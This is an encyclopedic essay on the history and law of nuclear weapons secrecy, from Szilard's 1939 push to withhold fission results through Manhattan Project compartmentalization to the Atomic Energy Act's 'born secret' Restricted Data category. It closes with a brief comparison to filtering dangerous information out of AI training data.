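# Nuclear weapons secrecy and the control of dangerous design information, from fission research to AI training data

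## What a nuclear secret is

Nuclear secrecy is the set of laws, rules and habits that governments use to restrict what people may learn and publish about nuclear weapons and the materials inside them. It began shortly before the Second World War, when physicists who had learned that uranium atoms can split tried to withhold some of their results. During the war the United States built a secret industry on that discovery, and afterwards it made the secrecy permanent. Other nuclear states have their own versions. In recent years people who work on artificial intelligence have raised the related question of whether developers should keep dangerous technical knowledge out of the text used to train AI models.

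The historian of science Steven Shapin (2021) writes in *Loose Talk* that a secret is something that certain people know and that certain others are not supposed to know. So a fact is always secret from particular people, and those who know it are not always the people one would expect. President Roosevelt kept the atomic bomb project from his vice-president, Harry Truman, while the physicist Klaus Fuchs was reporting on it to Moscow.

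### The weapons and their material

A fission weapon gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron, one of the particles that make up a nucleus, strikes a uranium or plutonium nucleus, the nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. With enough suitable material in one place, this chain reaction grows fast enough to explode. The bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 worked this way. A fusion weapon, also called a thermonuclear weapon or hydrogen bomb, gets much of its energy from joining light nuclei, which are forms of hydrogen. They join only under extreme heat and pressure, which a fission explosion supplies. A country that wants fusion weapons therefore has to master fission weapons first.

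The hard part of making either weapon is getting the fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium of a kind that can sustain the chain reaction. Less than one percent of natural uranium is the useful form, uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate the two by their very small difference in weight. *Secrecy in Three Acts* (Galison, 2010) describes the main American method of the 1940s. Engineers turned the uranium into a gas and pumped it against a porous barrier, which let slightly more of the lighter form through. Each pass separated so little that the plant had to repeat the step thousands of times. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so producers make it in a nuclear reactor and then chemically extract it from the intensely radioactive fuel. Both routes require large plants, skilled workers and a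 lot of time.

That difficulty suggested a way of controlling the bomb that depended little on secrecy. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan for international control of atomic energy, proposed guarding the material and letting the knowledge spread. Alex Wellerstein, whose history of American nuclear secrecy Shapin was reviewing, explains that thousands of tons of uranium ore are harder to send or hide than facts and plans. The plan failed in the politics of the early Cold War. Shapin reads the US Atomic Energy Act of the same year as based on the opposite view, that knowledge was what needed guarding. This slightly overstates the contrast, since the Act also gave the government a monopoly over fissile material, but Shapin is right that the control of knowledge was what was new.

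### Four kinds of information

Galison objects that Congress, in the Act, put scientific ideas, technological principles and the design of devices into a single legal category. It helps to treat these separately and to add a fourth kind of information, the skill of making things.

Scientific facts are statements about nature, such as that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. That fact fits in one sentence, and any competent laboratory can rediscover it without help. Harris (2021) observes in *How nuclear information has been hidden* that nuclear knowledge is harder to keep secret than most because it rests on physics open to anyone with the ability and the training. Officials have nonetheless tried to keep facts of nature secret. When the US government began to release wartime research in the late 1940s, it released the properties of the elements up to and including actinium,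 number 89 in the periodic table, but withheld those of thorium and heavier elements, including uranium and plutonium.

Design ideas are the principles by which a device works, without the measurements. A harmless example is using an explosive that tolerates shocks and fire, so that an accident is less likely to set it off. The US government acknowledges that its weapons have safety features of this sort. A design idea, too, fits into a sentence or a sketch. Finding it independently may take insight, but people who face the same problem can arrive at the same answer.

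Engineering detail consists of the dimensions, tolerances and specifications needed to build a weapon from an idea. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Wellerstein gave the width of a nozzle as typical of what censors delete from nuclear documents, and he found most such deletions boring. Drawings and tables can record nearly all engineering detail, but a single number from them is of little use without the rest of the design and a factory to build it.

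Production know-how is the ability to make the material and the parts reliably and in quantity. The part of it that documents do not fully convey, because people gain it by practice and by working beside skilled colleagues, is called tacit knowledge. Wellerstein, who last studied chemistry in high school, told D'Agostino that if someone gave him plutonium in one form and told him that chemistry would turn it into another, he would probably kill himself trying to do it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished "knowing-that" from "knowing-how" and held that nobody can derive the second from the first. Winston Churchill had something close to tacit knowledge in mind in November 1945, when he told the House of Commons that the Americans should keep to themselves their practical production methods, which nobody could hand over by sending formulas.

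Some technologies lack this gap between description and product. Wellerstein's example is a computer virus, because anyone who has the written code has the finished weapon.

American rules do not follow the four kinds exactly, and they often depend more on the amount of detail than on the kind of information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) lists subjects that officials should presume open and subjects that they should presume secret. Basic science is presumed open, but data on how materials behave under the conditions of a nuclear explosion are presumed secret if they are used mainly in weapons work. General descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material are open, but details of the critical steps are secret. Detailed weapon designs are also secret, even for weapons that the military has retired.

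### Marking a document and controlling a subject

Most government secrets have nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and they become secret because an official decides that they should. In the United States the rules for this come mainly from presidential orders, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains. The order in its title dates from 2009. Its text, the White House's *Classified National Security Information*, sets four conditions:

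- an official with the authority to classify makes the decision;
- the government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced;
- the information falls under one of eight headings, among them military plans, intelligence sources and weapons of mass destruction;
- the official concludes that disclosure could reasonably be expected to harm national security, and can say what the harm would be.

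If there is significant doubt about whether information needs to be classified, the official must leave it unclassified. Basic research with no clear bearing on national security may not be classified. The official marks a classified document with its level, the reason, who classified it and a date or event on which the secrecy ends. If the official cannot determine an earlier date, the term is ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information. The order allows a longer term for information that would expose a human source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

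New decisions that information is secret are a small part of classification work. Anyone who copies or summarizes a secret passage into a new document must carry over its marking. Officials also apply markings from a classification guide, an official list of which facts on a subject are secret, at what level, and which may be released. According to Shapin, there were 53,425 new decisions in 2015, while 52.8 million documents took their classification from another source.

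The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, controls nuclear information by subject. Its category of Restricted Data covers information on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material, and the use of that material for energy, unless the government has declassified it. Information in this category is controlled even if no official has marked it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, new information that fits the definition is presumed secret until the Department of Energy's classification director rules on it.

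In practice, the two systems differ in how they treat information before anyone has decided whether to classify it. A new government report on tank armor is open until an official classifies it, except that staff who believe an authorized official ought to classify it must protect it for up to 30 days. A new calculation about a warhead is secret from the start. The director cannot keep it classified if there is significant doubt about the need to do so, and the same test applies to the armor report.

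They differ in two further ways. Restricted Data has no expiry date, and the regulations forbid automatic declassification, though the Department of Energy must review its guides at least every five years. The Act's definition also applies whether or not the government owns or paid for the information. The phrase "born secret" comes from this and describes a reading of the law under which nuclear weapons information is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

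Under either system, a leak does not declassify information, so a fact can appear in a newspaper and still be legally secret. According to Wellerstein, people inside the system are often poor at telling what is classified from what is unknown to the public, because they have little practice in looking up what outsiders already know.

### Levels, clearances and need to know

The presidential order and the Restricted Data system use the same three levels, which rank information by the harm its release could do. Top Secret applies when release could cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, and Secret when it could cause serious damage. Confidential is the lowest level. Under the order, it applies when release could cause some damage, and for Restricted Data, when release could cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The level is separate from the legal category,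 so a document can be both Secret and Restricted Data.

Under the presidential order, a person must meet three requirements to read classified information. An agency must have found the person eligible, which is usually called granting a security clearance. The person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. The person must also have a need to know, meaning that his or her work requires this particular information. A Top Secret clearance therefore gives no general right to read Top Secret files, and an engineer who works on one component may never see the plans for the next. Compartmentalization applies the same rule to a whole organization, so that each worker gets only the information needed for his or her own task. Agencies can waive the need to know for historians and former presidents, and in an emergency an agency head can disclose secrets to people who have no clearance.

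### Why restrict a fact at all

According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, governments classify information either because it gives the nation a significant advantage over its adversaries or because it would give them an advantage that could seriously damage the nation. Such an advantage rarely lasts. Secrecy gains the nation time, but only if the information is useful, hard to find independently, and not already known to the other side.

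Wartime radar secrets lost their value quickly. British and German scientists kept detecting and countering each other's equipment, and Galison writes that a leading-edge set from 1943 was obsolete and not worth protecting a year later. A fact about plutonium, by contrast, remains true, and it loses its value as a secret when a rival discovers it. After the first Soviet test in August 1949, American officials could no longer hope to keep the atomic bomb from Moscow, and they turned to protecting whatever might keep the United States ahead.

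The usefulness condition is strict, because keeping a design idea secret delays a rival's first weapon only if the rival is waiting for that idea. Suppose a rival would need two years to work it out. Secrecy then delays the weapon by at most two years. If the rival's uranium plant will not be ready for five years, its scientists can work on the design in the meantime and the secret causes no delay. Wellerstein thinks that information people can write down has seldom decided whether a country got the bomb. The best case for secrecy is that even a modest delay or added expense may leave more time for diplomacy. He takes this argument seriously but calls it hard to prove.

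Officials also have a reason for caution, because they can release a secret later but cannot take back a release. Wellerstein recalls Lewis Strauss, a former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program after the war, saying roughly this. For any single fact, the benefit of release tends to look small and the worst case very bad, so waiting seems sensible each time, and the stock of secrets grows. This secrecy slows science, leads the public to leave nuclear policy to the few people with clearances, and helps hide abuses such as the injection of plutonium into patients without their consent in the 1940s, which Harris recounts. It is also expensive. By Shapin's figure, the whole American classification system, nuclear and otherwise, cost almost $17 billion in 2016.

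### How a language model learns from text

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns first from pretraining data, a very large body of text that includes much of the public web. The model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer has the model predict the next word or part of a word in a passage, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. After many repetitions, the weights encode grammar, facts, and ways of explaining and solving problems. The model can then answer questions about the documents without access to them, and it can sometimes reproduce passages, although it does not store a library of the documents. Anyone who has the weights therefore has much of what the model learned. If a model is open-weight,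 anyone can download, run and modify its weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Some researchers and developers worry that a model trained on scattered technical literature could bring together information relevant to a weapon and explain it to someone who could not have worked it out alone. They want to prevent this by data filtering, which means removing chosen documents from the training text so that the model does not learn what they contain.

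## Withheld papers and wartime compartments, 1939 to 1945

The first people who tried to control nuclear information were physicists, acting without legal authority. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone knew that uranium could split. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs his campaign for secrecy from letters, cables and interviews. Szilard patented his idea in Britain and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for money, and they found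 secrecy foreign to science because they relied on open criticism to catch mistakes.

### The appeal of 1939

News of fission reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction was possible only if each fission released enough neutrons, and nobody had yet measured how many it released. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought they should assume that the chain reaction would work and take precautions.

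On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He explained that physicists in America might agree to stop publishing, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments but did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March it reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

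The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the journal to delay publication. When the French note appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard objected that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission.

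Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris on 31 March. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington that had also detected neutrons agreed to hold back future papers. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also joined, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could hide important results from military experts.

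Joliot's group refused to withhold its papers. Its first cable called the proposal very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington work. This was partly a misunderstanding, since a later news release wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of that work. The Washington group had seen only the few neutrons that emerge seconds after fission, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Joliot also refused because he believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues expected somebody else to publish if they did not, and they needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. Fermi had referred the question to George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist. After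 the French refused, Pegram judged secrecy hopeless, and the American papers went to print.

A voluntary pact of this kind protects a result only while every laboratory able to find it keeps quiet. Each member gives up credit, and perhaps funding, to keep the result from Germany. Once one laboratory publishes, Germany has the result and the others gain nothing by staying silent, so they publish too. A laboratory that expects a rival to publish therefore has reason to publish first, which is roughly how the French reasoned. Szilard thought he could persuade Joliot by continuing to withhold American results, since the Americans would then read French results while Joliot saw none of theirs. This might have worked on a laboratory that depended on American findings, but Joliot's group was keeping pace with Columbia on its own.

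On 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The figure was too high, and it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. Szilard's effort came close to succeeding, as Weart writes, and a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the plan more credible in Paris. But Weart's judgment that it "failed disastrously" is too strong for the German side, since the program the French paper helped to start never produced a working reactor.

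### The Breit committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. The US government's Advisory Committee on Uranium took no interest in controlling publication, even when Szilard suggested extra pay for young physicists who held back papers before they had established their reputations. In April 1940 an admiral observing one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they felt necessary.

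Szilard had already held back his own paper on reactors. He also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was in proof. In late May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn common uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium.

Then, on 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the intermediate step toward Turner's element. According to Weart, they had not seen that their work on new elements had any bearing on fission. Quist's chapter *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* adds that some British scientists were irritated enough to protest through their embassy. Authors cannot be expected to withhold a result if they do not know why it matters, so someone with a wider view of the field has to read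 the paper before it is published.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had started to arrange this at about the beginning of June. He spoke up for censorship at a meeting of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and became chairman of a new subcommittee on uranium. On his own initiative he wrote to journal editors and proposed the following procedure:

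1. Before a journal printed a paper on fission, the paper went to Breit's committee.
2. The committee passed it around by mail for comment.
3. If the readers thought it harmless, the journal could print it. If they thought it sensitive, the committee withheld it and sent copies only to a limited number of researchers.
4. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit.

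The original date protected priority, the credit for making a discovery first. Weart says that within a few weeks Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research, without government participation. Breit succeeded partly because nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*. Germany was also defeating France that month, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The French and British had also stopped publishing, so an American who waited no longer risked losing credit for a discovery to a paper from Paris.

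The most important withheld papers were two letters on the discovery of plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg and his Berkeley colleagues submitted in January and March 1941. McMillan, whose neptunium letter had caused the protests, was an author of the first. The *Physical Review* held both until April 1946. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) prints the correspondence about their release. Tate had a list of 18 withheld letters and articles ready to print, and he asked Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, whether publishing them was wise. Condon thought further delay would harm research, but the "spy scare hysteria" of the time made him want to check first. Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as head of the bomb project's declassification committee, replied that such an article belonged to its author. He thought that neither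 author nor editor was legally obliged to consult anyone, but that a prudent editor would take advice in case an article broke the Espionage Act.

The promise about priority was kept. Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. But the papers were not always published with their original wording. In *Secrets*, a review of Wellerstein's history, Bernstein quotes the journal's note on another plutonium letter that appeared in 1946. The note gives the original date of receipt but adds that the text had been changed "by omissions" to meet the declassification standards of the time.

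### Did a withheld measurement mislead Germany?

The usual evidence that withholding worked concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slower neutrons split uranium more readily. Candidates included graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got an encouragingly low figure. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but he withheld it when Pegram asked him to.

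In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen concluded from their own measurement that graphite was unsuitable. The German program turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart argues that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Quist argues similarly. After the war Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German program, blamed Bothe's experiment for the decision against graphite.

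*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) re-examines the German wartime reports and concludes instead that Bothe was right that the graphite available to him was unsuitable. He had overestimated the neutron absorption, partly because he relied on an inaccurate value that Fermi was also using, but the graphite did contain too much boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron within months. In its February 1942 review of the project, the German army acknowledged the contamination but still ruled out graphite, because it believed that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke, the best raw material for graphite, in January 1940. Coke of any kind was scarce, and the steel industry needed it.

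American physicists also came close to giving up on graphite. Park and colleagues think Fermi's favorable figure of 1940 almost certainly resulted from experimental error, and a repeat in 1942 gave a less favorable one. In early 1941 even Szilard thought other moderators looked more promising. The Americans succeeded after they found an unusually pure coke from a Pennsylvania oil company and the government made graphite enough of a priority to take over a manufacturer's production.

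The claim that Germany failed to build a reactor because one number went unpublished therefore looks weak. German scientists found the contamination without American help, but they lacked clean raw material and a government willing to divert it from steel. They were already looking for pure carbon in March 1940, when physicists in Göttingen tested a range of carbon materials for boron, though a published figure, even a wrong one, might have encouraged them to look harder that year. The withheld result may also have misdirected an ally, a possibility that Park and colleagues do not discuss. According to Weart, British researchers also regarded carbon as an unlikely choice, following the French refugees who had joined them.

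### Georgy Flerov and the missing papers

Georgy Flerov was a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck. Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941, when most physicists moved to war work, and Flerov could not persuade his colleagues or government officials to restart it. He then noticed that American journals were publishing no new papers on nuclear physics. According to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, he concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

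Igor Golovin, the biographer of the Soviet bomb program's scientific leader, recalled that Americans did not respond to the paper on Flerov's discovery, and that this helped convince the Soviets that America was developing the bomb. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes his recollection.

Breit's committee could hide what American physicists had found, but it could not easily hide that they had stopped publishing, because they had published freely until mid-1940 and any specialist could see the gap. The committee let harmless papers through, but evidently too few to disguise it. Flerov inferred from the gap that the Americans probably thought a weapon was possible, which is useful for a government to know when deciding whether to fund research, though he learned nothing about how to build one. His inference was a good guess, but still a guess, since American physicists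 might have left nuclear research for other war work, as Soviet physicists had.

The reviewer of Holloway's book thinks it is unclear whether Flerov's letter made a difference by itself. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biographical note, says that the authorities recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

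### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

Breit's committee kept results from outside readers. Compartmentalization also limits what people inside a project can tell one another. Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 15-11*, note that the American state had almost no framework for secrecy until the 1940s and improvised one.

Quist shows that civilian science administrators introduced the compartments that many scientists later blamed on the army. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, the president of the Carnegie Institution, became head of the National Defense Research Committee, a new government body meant to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. The committee had to convince many skeptical officers that academics could keep secrets. Its members and staff swore allegiance to the United States, its chief investigators signed secrecy pledges, and it adopted compartmentalization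 as a principle. The committee's secretary later wrote that such rigid compartmentalization had been unnecessary, although it had probably made the armed services more willing to share their secrets.

The army took over the bomb work in 1942, in what became the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves strictly enforced compartmentalization in the factories as well as the laboratories. Some equipment orders required manufacture and assembly at different sites. Managers split up the blueprints of production plants and divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers to disguise what the materials were for.

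Groves gave more than one reason for this. In 1946 he told the Senate that he was following written instructions from President Roosevelt. In 1954 he testified that if he had told the leading scientists about the whole project, they would "just be frittering from one thing to another" instead of doing their own jobs. His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, later wrote that a high degree of secrecy was essential to keep others from interfering with a command like Groves's. Quist suspects that Groves had this in mind too, in which case some of the secrecy had little to do with Germany.

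Szilard argued against compartments before the Senate in December 1945. He said they had kept American scientists from realizing, in the fall of 1940, that they could separate enough of the useful form of uranium for bombs. British scientists, who did not work in compartments, reached this conclusion and told Washington in mid-1941. Without this delay, Szilard claimed, America would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. Nobody can check that, and an earlier insight would have helped only if the government had also built the huge separation plants earlier. But Quist supports part of the complaint. He thinks American work probably lost significant time because the chairman of the Advisory Committee on Uranium did not pass on an early draft of the British findings, and because Breit was so secretive about one line of bomb research.

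The evidence of delay is better for a uranium separation method that the Navy had been developing. Groves knew of the Navy's pilot plant in December 1942, but the Manhattan Project did not adopt the method until 1944. According to Szilard, it did so only because at least two scientists broke the rules and told Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, about the method. An army representative told senators that the resulting plant had shortened the war by a week. Szilard also said that men from other sites regularly came to his office and told him things he was not supposed to know, asking only that he not name them to the army.

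The evidence that compartments hid a dangerous error is weaker. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who worked on uranium separation, testified that staff at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had learned of the risk of an accidental chain reaction only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit. But a plant veteran told Quist in 1988 that the staff had already known of the risk and had designed their equipment to account for it. The plant adopted the larger safety margin that the visitor recommended, but later measurements showed that the original equipment would have been safe.

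Harris notes that Bohr and Oppenheimer regarded the wartime secrecy as contrary to scientific ideals. Teller, who had pressed Fermi for secrecy in 1939, came to think it got in the way of developing weapons.

In June 1943 the Office of Censorship, a wartime agency that relied on the voluntary cooperation of editors and broadcasters, asked them not to mention atomic energy or uranium research. Editors largely complied, but the government sometimes published such information itself. Quist cites the *Minerals Yearbook* of 1943, which reported that a government program had greatly stimulated uranium production, and that physics laboratories were using most of the supply to study uranium "as a source of energy". Oppenheimer testified in 1945 that probably every physicist in the country had known a year earlier what Los Alamos was doing, because so many well-known scientists had gathered in such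 a remote place. These physicists did not talk about it, and most of the public learned of the project only after Hiroshima.

### The exception at Los Alamos

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, also divided its staff, but it let its scientists talk to each other. Bernstein describes a system of colored badges. Security staff with yellow badges could enter the technical areas but received no classified information. Clerks and warehouse workers wore blue badges and could see information such as names and schedules. Technicians and secretaries wore red and learned what their own jobs required. Scientists wore white, and Oppenheimer started a weekly colloquium for everyone with a white badge. There, a physicist could hear about another group's problem and offer a solution, or notice a mistake the group had missed. Exchanges with other sites remained difficult. For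 example, Los Alamos and the project's Chicago laboratory could share information only under extensive protocols.

In 1942 Oppenheimer took over part of the Chicago work from Breit, who had resigned partly because he thought the laboratory was too lax about security. Breit's worry was reasonable, because open discussion lets a disloyal employee learn more than his own job would teach him. Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, was reporting to Moscow.

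## The law that makes nuclear information secret from its creation

Wartime secrecy bound people who had joined the bomb project, signed pledges or agreed to cooperate. Quist writes that all information on atomic energy inside the Manhattan Project was "born classified", and that officials gave little thought to which facts needed secrecy until they considered releasing some. After the war, many of the project's scientists returned to universities, and companies took an interest in nuclear power. Congress wanted a law that would cover these scientists and companies too.

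### From dissemination to control

Senator Brien McMahon introduced the first draft of the Atomic Energy Act on 20 December 1945. Its section on "Dissemination of Information" would have let basic science circulate freely, and "related technical information" circulate once officials had found it harmless. According to Galison, even uncleared technical information would not automatically have come under the Espionage Act of 1917, the general law against spying.

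According to Quist, Congress abandoned this distinction because legislators found it hard to say where basic science ended, worried that the Espionage Act was too weak to protect atomic information, and learned early in 1946 that Soviet agents had been collecting such information in the United States and Canada. In *Liminal 1946* (2013), a chronology on his blog *Restricted Data*, Wellerstein dates the change to April 1946. That month the Senate committee added the category of Restricted Data, gave the military an official role in the new Atomic Energy Commission, and replaced the section on dissemination with one called "Control of Information". Scientists protested in vain, and the Act became law on 1 August.

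The committee had already heard about one weakness of the Espionage Act in February, when its chairman asked Captain Robert Lavender, a government patent adviser, what officials could do about an inventor or company that worked on atomic energy at its own expense. Lavender answered, in an exchange Galison quotes, that part of the Act covered only information that came from some relation with the government, so officials would have to approach the inventor and place him under the Act before they could forbid disclosure. Restricted Data has no such requirement. The new law also allowed its heaviest penalties in peacetime, while the Espionage Act had reserved its own for wartime.

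### What Congress changed in 1954

By 1953 American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and that December President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology with other countries in his Atoms for Peace speech. The 1946 Act was an obstacle to both. It was based on the assumption that helping a country build reactors would also help it toward a bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 permitted such help and relied on safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

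Quist finds that the 1954 Act barely changed the definition of Restricted Data but made it easier to share and release. The 1946 Act allowed the Commission to release data only if publication would not "adversely affect" national security. The 1954 Act allows release if publication would not create "undue risk", so officials may accept some risk in return for a benefit. It also names industrial progress and public understanding as reasons to circulate information, while the earlier Act named only scientific progress. From April 1955 the Commission issued access permits, which let companies use Restricted Data on civilian nuclear energy in their own business. The Commission also introduced a limited clearance for people who needed only the less sensitive material.

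### The definition, clause by clause

The definition in the 1954 Act, which is still in force, begins "all data concerning". In *About the blog*, Wellerstein calls this wording deliberately expansive, stressing that Congress did not limit it to data "created by the government" or data that an official thinks dangerous. The word "concerning" widens the definition further, since a fact can concern a weapon without helping anyone to make one.

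Three subjects follow:

1. The "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". The 1946 Act did not mention design, though officials could hardly have treated a bomb's design as unrelated to its manufacture. "Utilization" brings in military matters such as how many weapons exist and where the forces keep them.
2. The "production of special nuclear material", which is the Act's name for plutonium and enriched uranium. This covers enrichment plants even if their owners intend only to fuel power stations.
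3. The "use of special nuclear material in the production of energy", which covers reactors. Officials have since released most of what concerns civilian power stations.

The definition ends with an exception for data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Declassified data can be published, while removed data stays secret under another category, usually Formerly Restricted Data. Officials can also work with the intelligence agencies to transfer information about foreign nuclear programs. Quist infers from this that the Act treats foreign discoveries as Restricted Data too.

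The exception applies only after an official decision. For example, the statement that the Hiroshima bomb used uranium falls under the first subject, and it is unrestricted today because the government released it.

### Who may not tell whom

The Act's main offence, in section 224, is communicating Restricted Data. It applies to anyone who has the data, lawfully or unlawfully, and the penalty depends on what the person intended or had reason to believe. The Act does not forbid anyone to discover Restricted Data or write it down.

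| Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty today |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone communicates Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life imprisonment |
| Anyone communicates Restricted Data | Reason to believe that someone will use the data for either purpose | Ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| Anyone acquires Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life imprisonment |
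| A present or former official, soldier, contractor or licensee knowingly communicates Restricted Data to an unauthorized person | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data are restricted and the recipient unauthorized | A $12,500 fine |

In 1946 Congress also allowed the death penalty for communicating the data with intent to injure the United States, if the jury recommended it. Congress abolished that penalty in 1969.

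The second row matters most for an author or publisher, because a prosecutor need only show that the author had reason to expect a foreign nation to gain an advantage, not that the author wished anyone harm. The Act makes no exception for allies. A physicist who publishes an original weapon design in a magazine has reason to expect that foreign governments will read it. But the clause does protect someone who had no reason to see that the data were useful, and a prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that the author had such a reason.

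James Newman, former counsel to the Senate committee that wrote the 1946 Act, attacked these provisions in a Yale law journal soon after the Act passed. As Galison recounts, Newman objected that scientists now had to judge the loyalty and discretion of everyone they talked to, and risked prison if they judged wrongly. He thought only "superstitious dread" could explain a peacetime death penalty for offences such as mutilating a sketch related to atomic research.

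When Congress came to revise the Act, lawyers raised the case of the innocent author. Representative Carl Durham asked whether a physicist who had never dealt with the Commission or seen a secret document could write a newspaper article that officials would regard as classified, and he thought it possible. Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired a committee of the New York City bar, said he was troubled by the "complete absence of any exception for the wholly innocent communication". This slightly overstates the criminal offence, given the requirement of intent or reason to believe, but it is a fair description of the category itself, since an innocent author's data are still restricted.

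Section 232 of the 1954 Act lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, an order forbidding someone to act, by showing that the person is about to violate the Act. An injunction is more useful to the government than prosecution, because a trial after publication cannot make the information secret again. It also threatens free speech much more, because a judge can stop an article before any jury has considered whether the author committed a crime.

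### Formerly Restricted Data and controlled unclassified information

Under the 1946 Act, soldiers who handled nuclear weapons needed the Commission's special clearance even for information about storing or using them. To solve this problem, Congress created a category in 1954 that officials later named Formerly Restricted Data. Information enters this category only when the Department of Energy, which took over this task from the Commission, and the Department of Defense agree that it relates mainly to the military use of weapons and that the ordinary system for defence secrets can protect it. People with military clearances can then read it. The name misleads many readers, because the information is still classified. Officials may not give it to another country without a formal cooperation agreement. If the two departments disagree about publishing it, the president decides.

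Two later amendments restrict information that is not classified at all. In 1980 Congress added section 147, which allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses civilian nuclear plants, to protect details of how plants guard their material. Section 148 followed in 1981 at the Department of Energy's request and created Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information. As *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* sets out, the information must come from the government's atomic energy defence programs and concern one of three subjects:

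- the design of plants that produce or use nuclear material;
- security measures for those plants and their material;
- the design, manufacture or use of weapons or components that were once classified as Restricted Data.

A fact about a weapon can therefore stop being Restricted Data and still be withheld from the public. To withhold it, the Secretary of Energy must determine that disclosure "could reasonably be expected" to have a significant adverse effect. Congress argued over that phrase when it wrote section 147. Quist explains that legislators rejected "could have" because the agency might withhold information without showing even a slight probability of harm. They also rejected "is likely to" because the agency would have had to show that harm was more probable than not.

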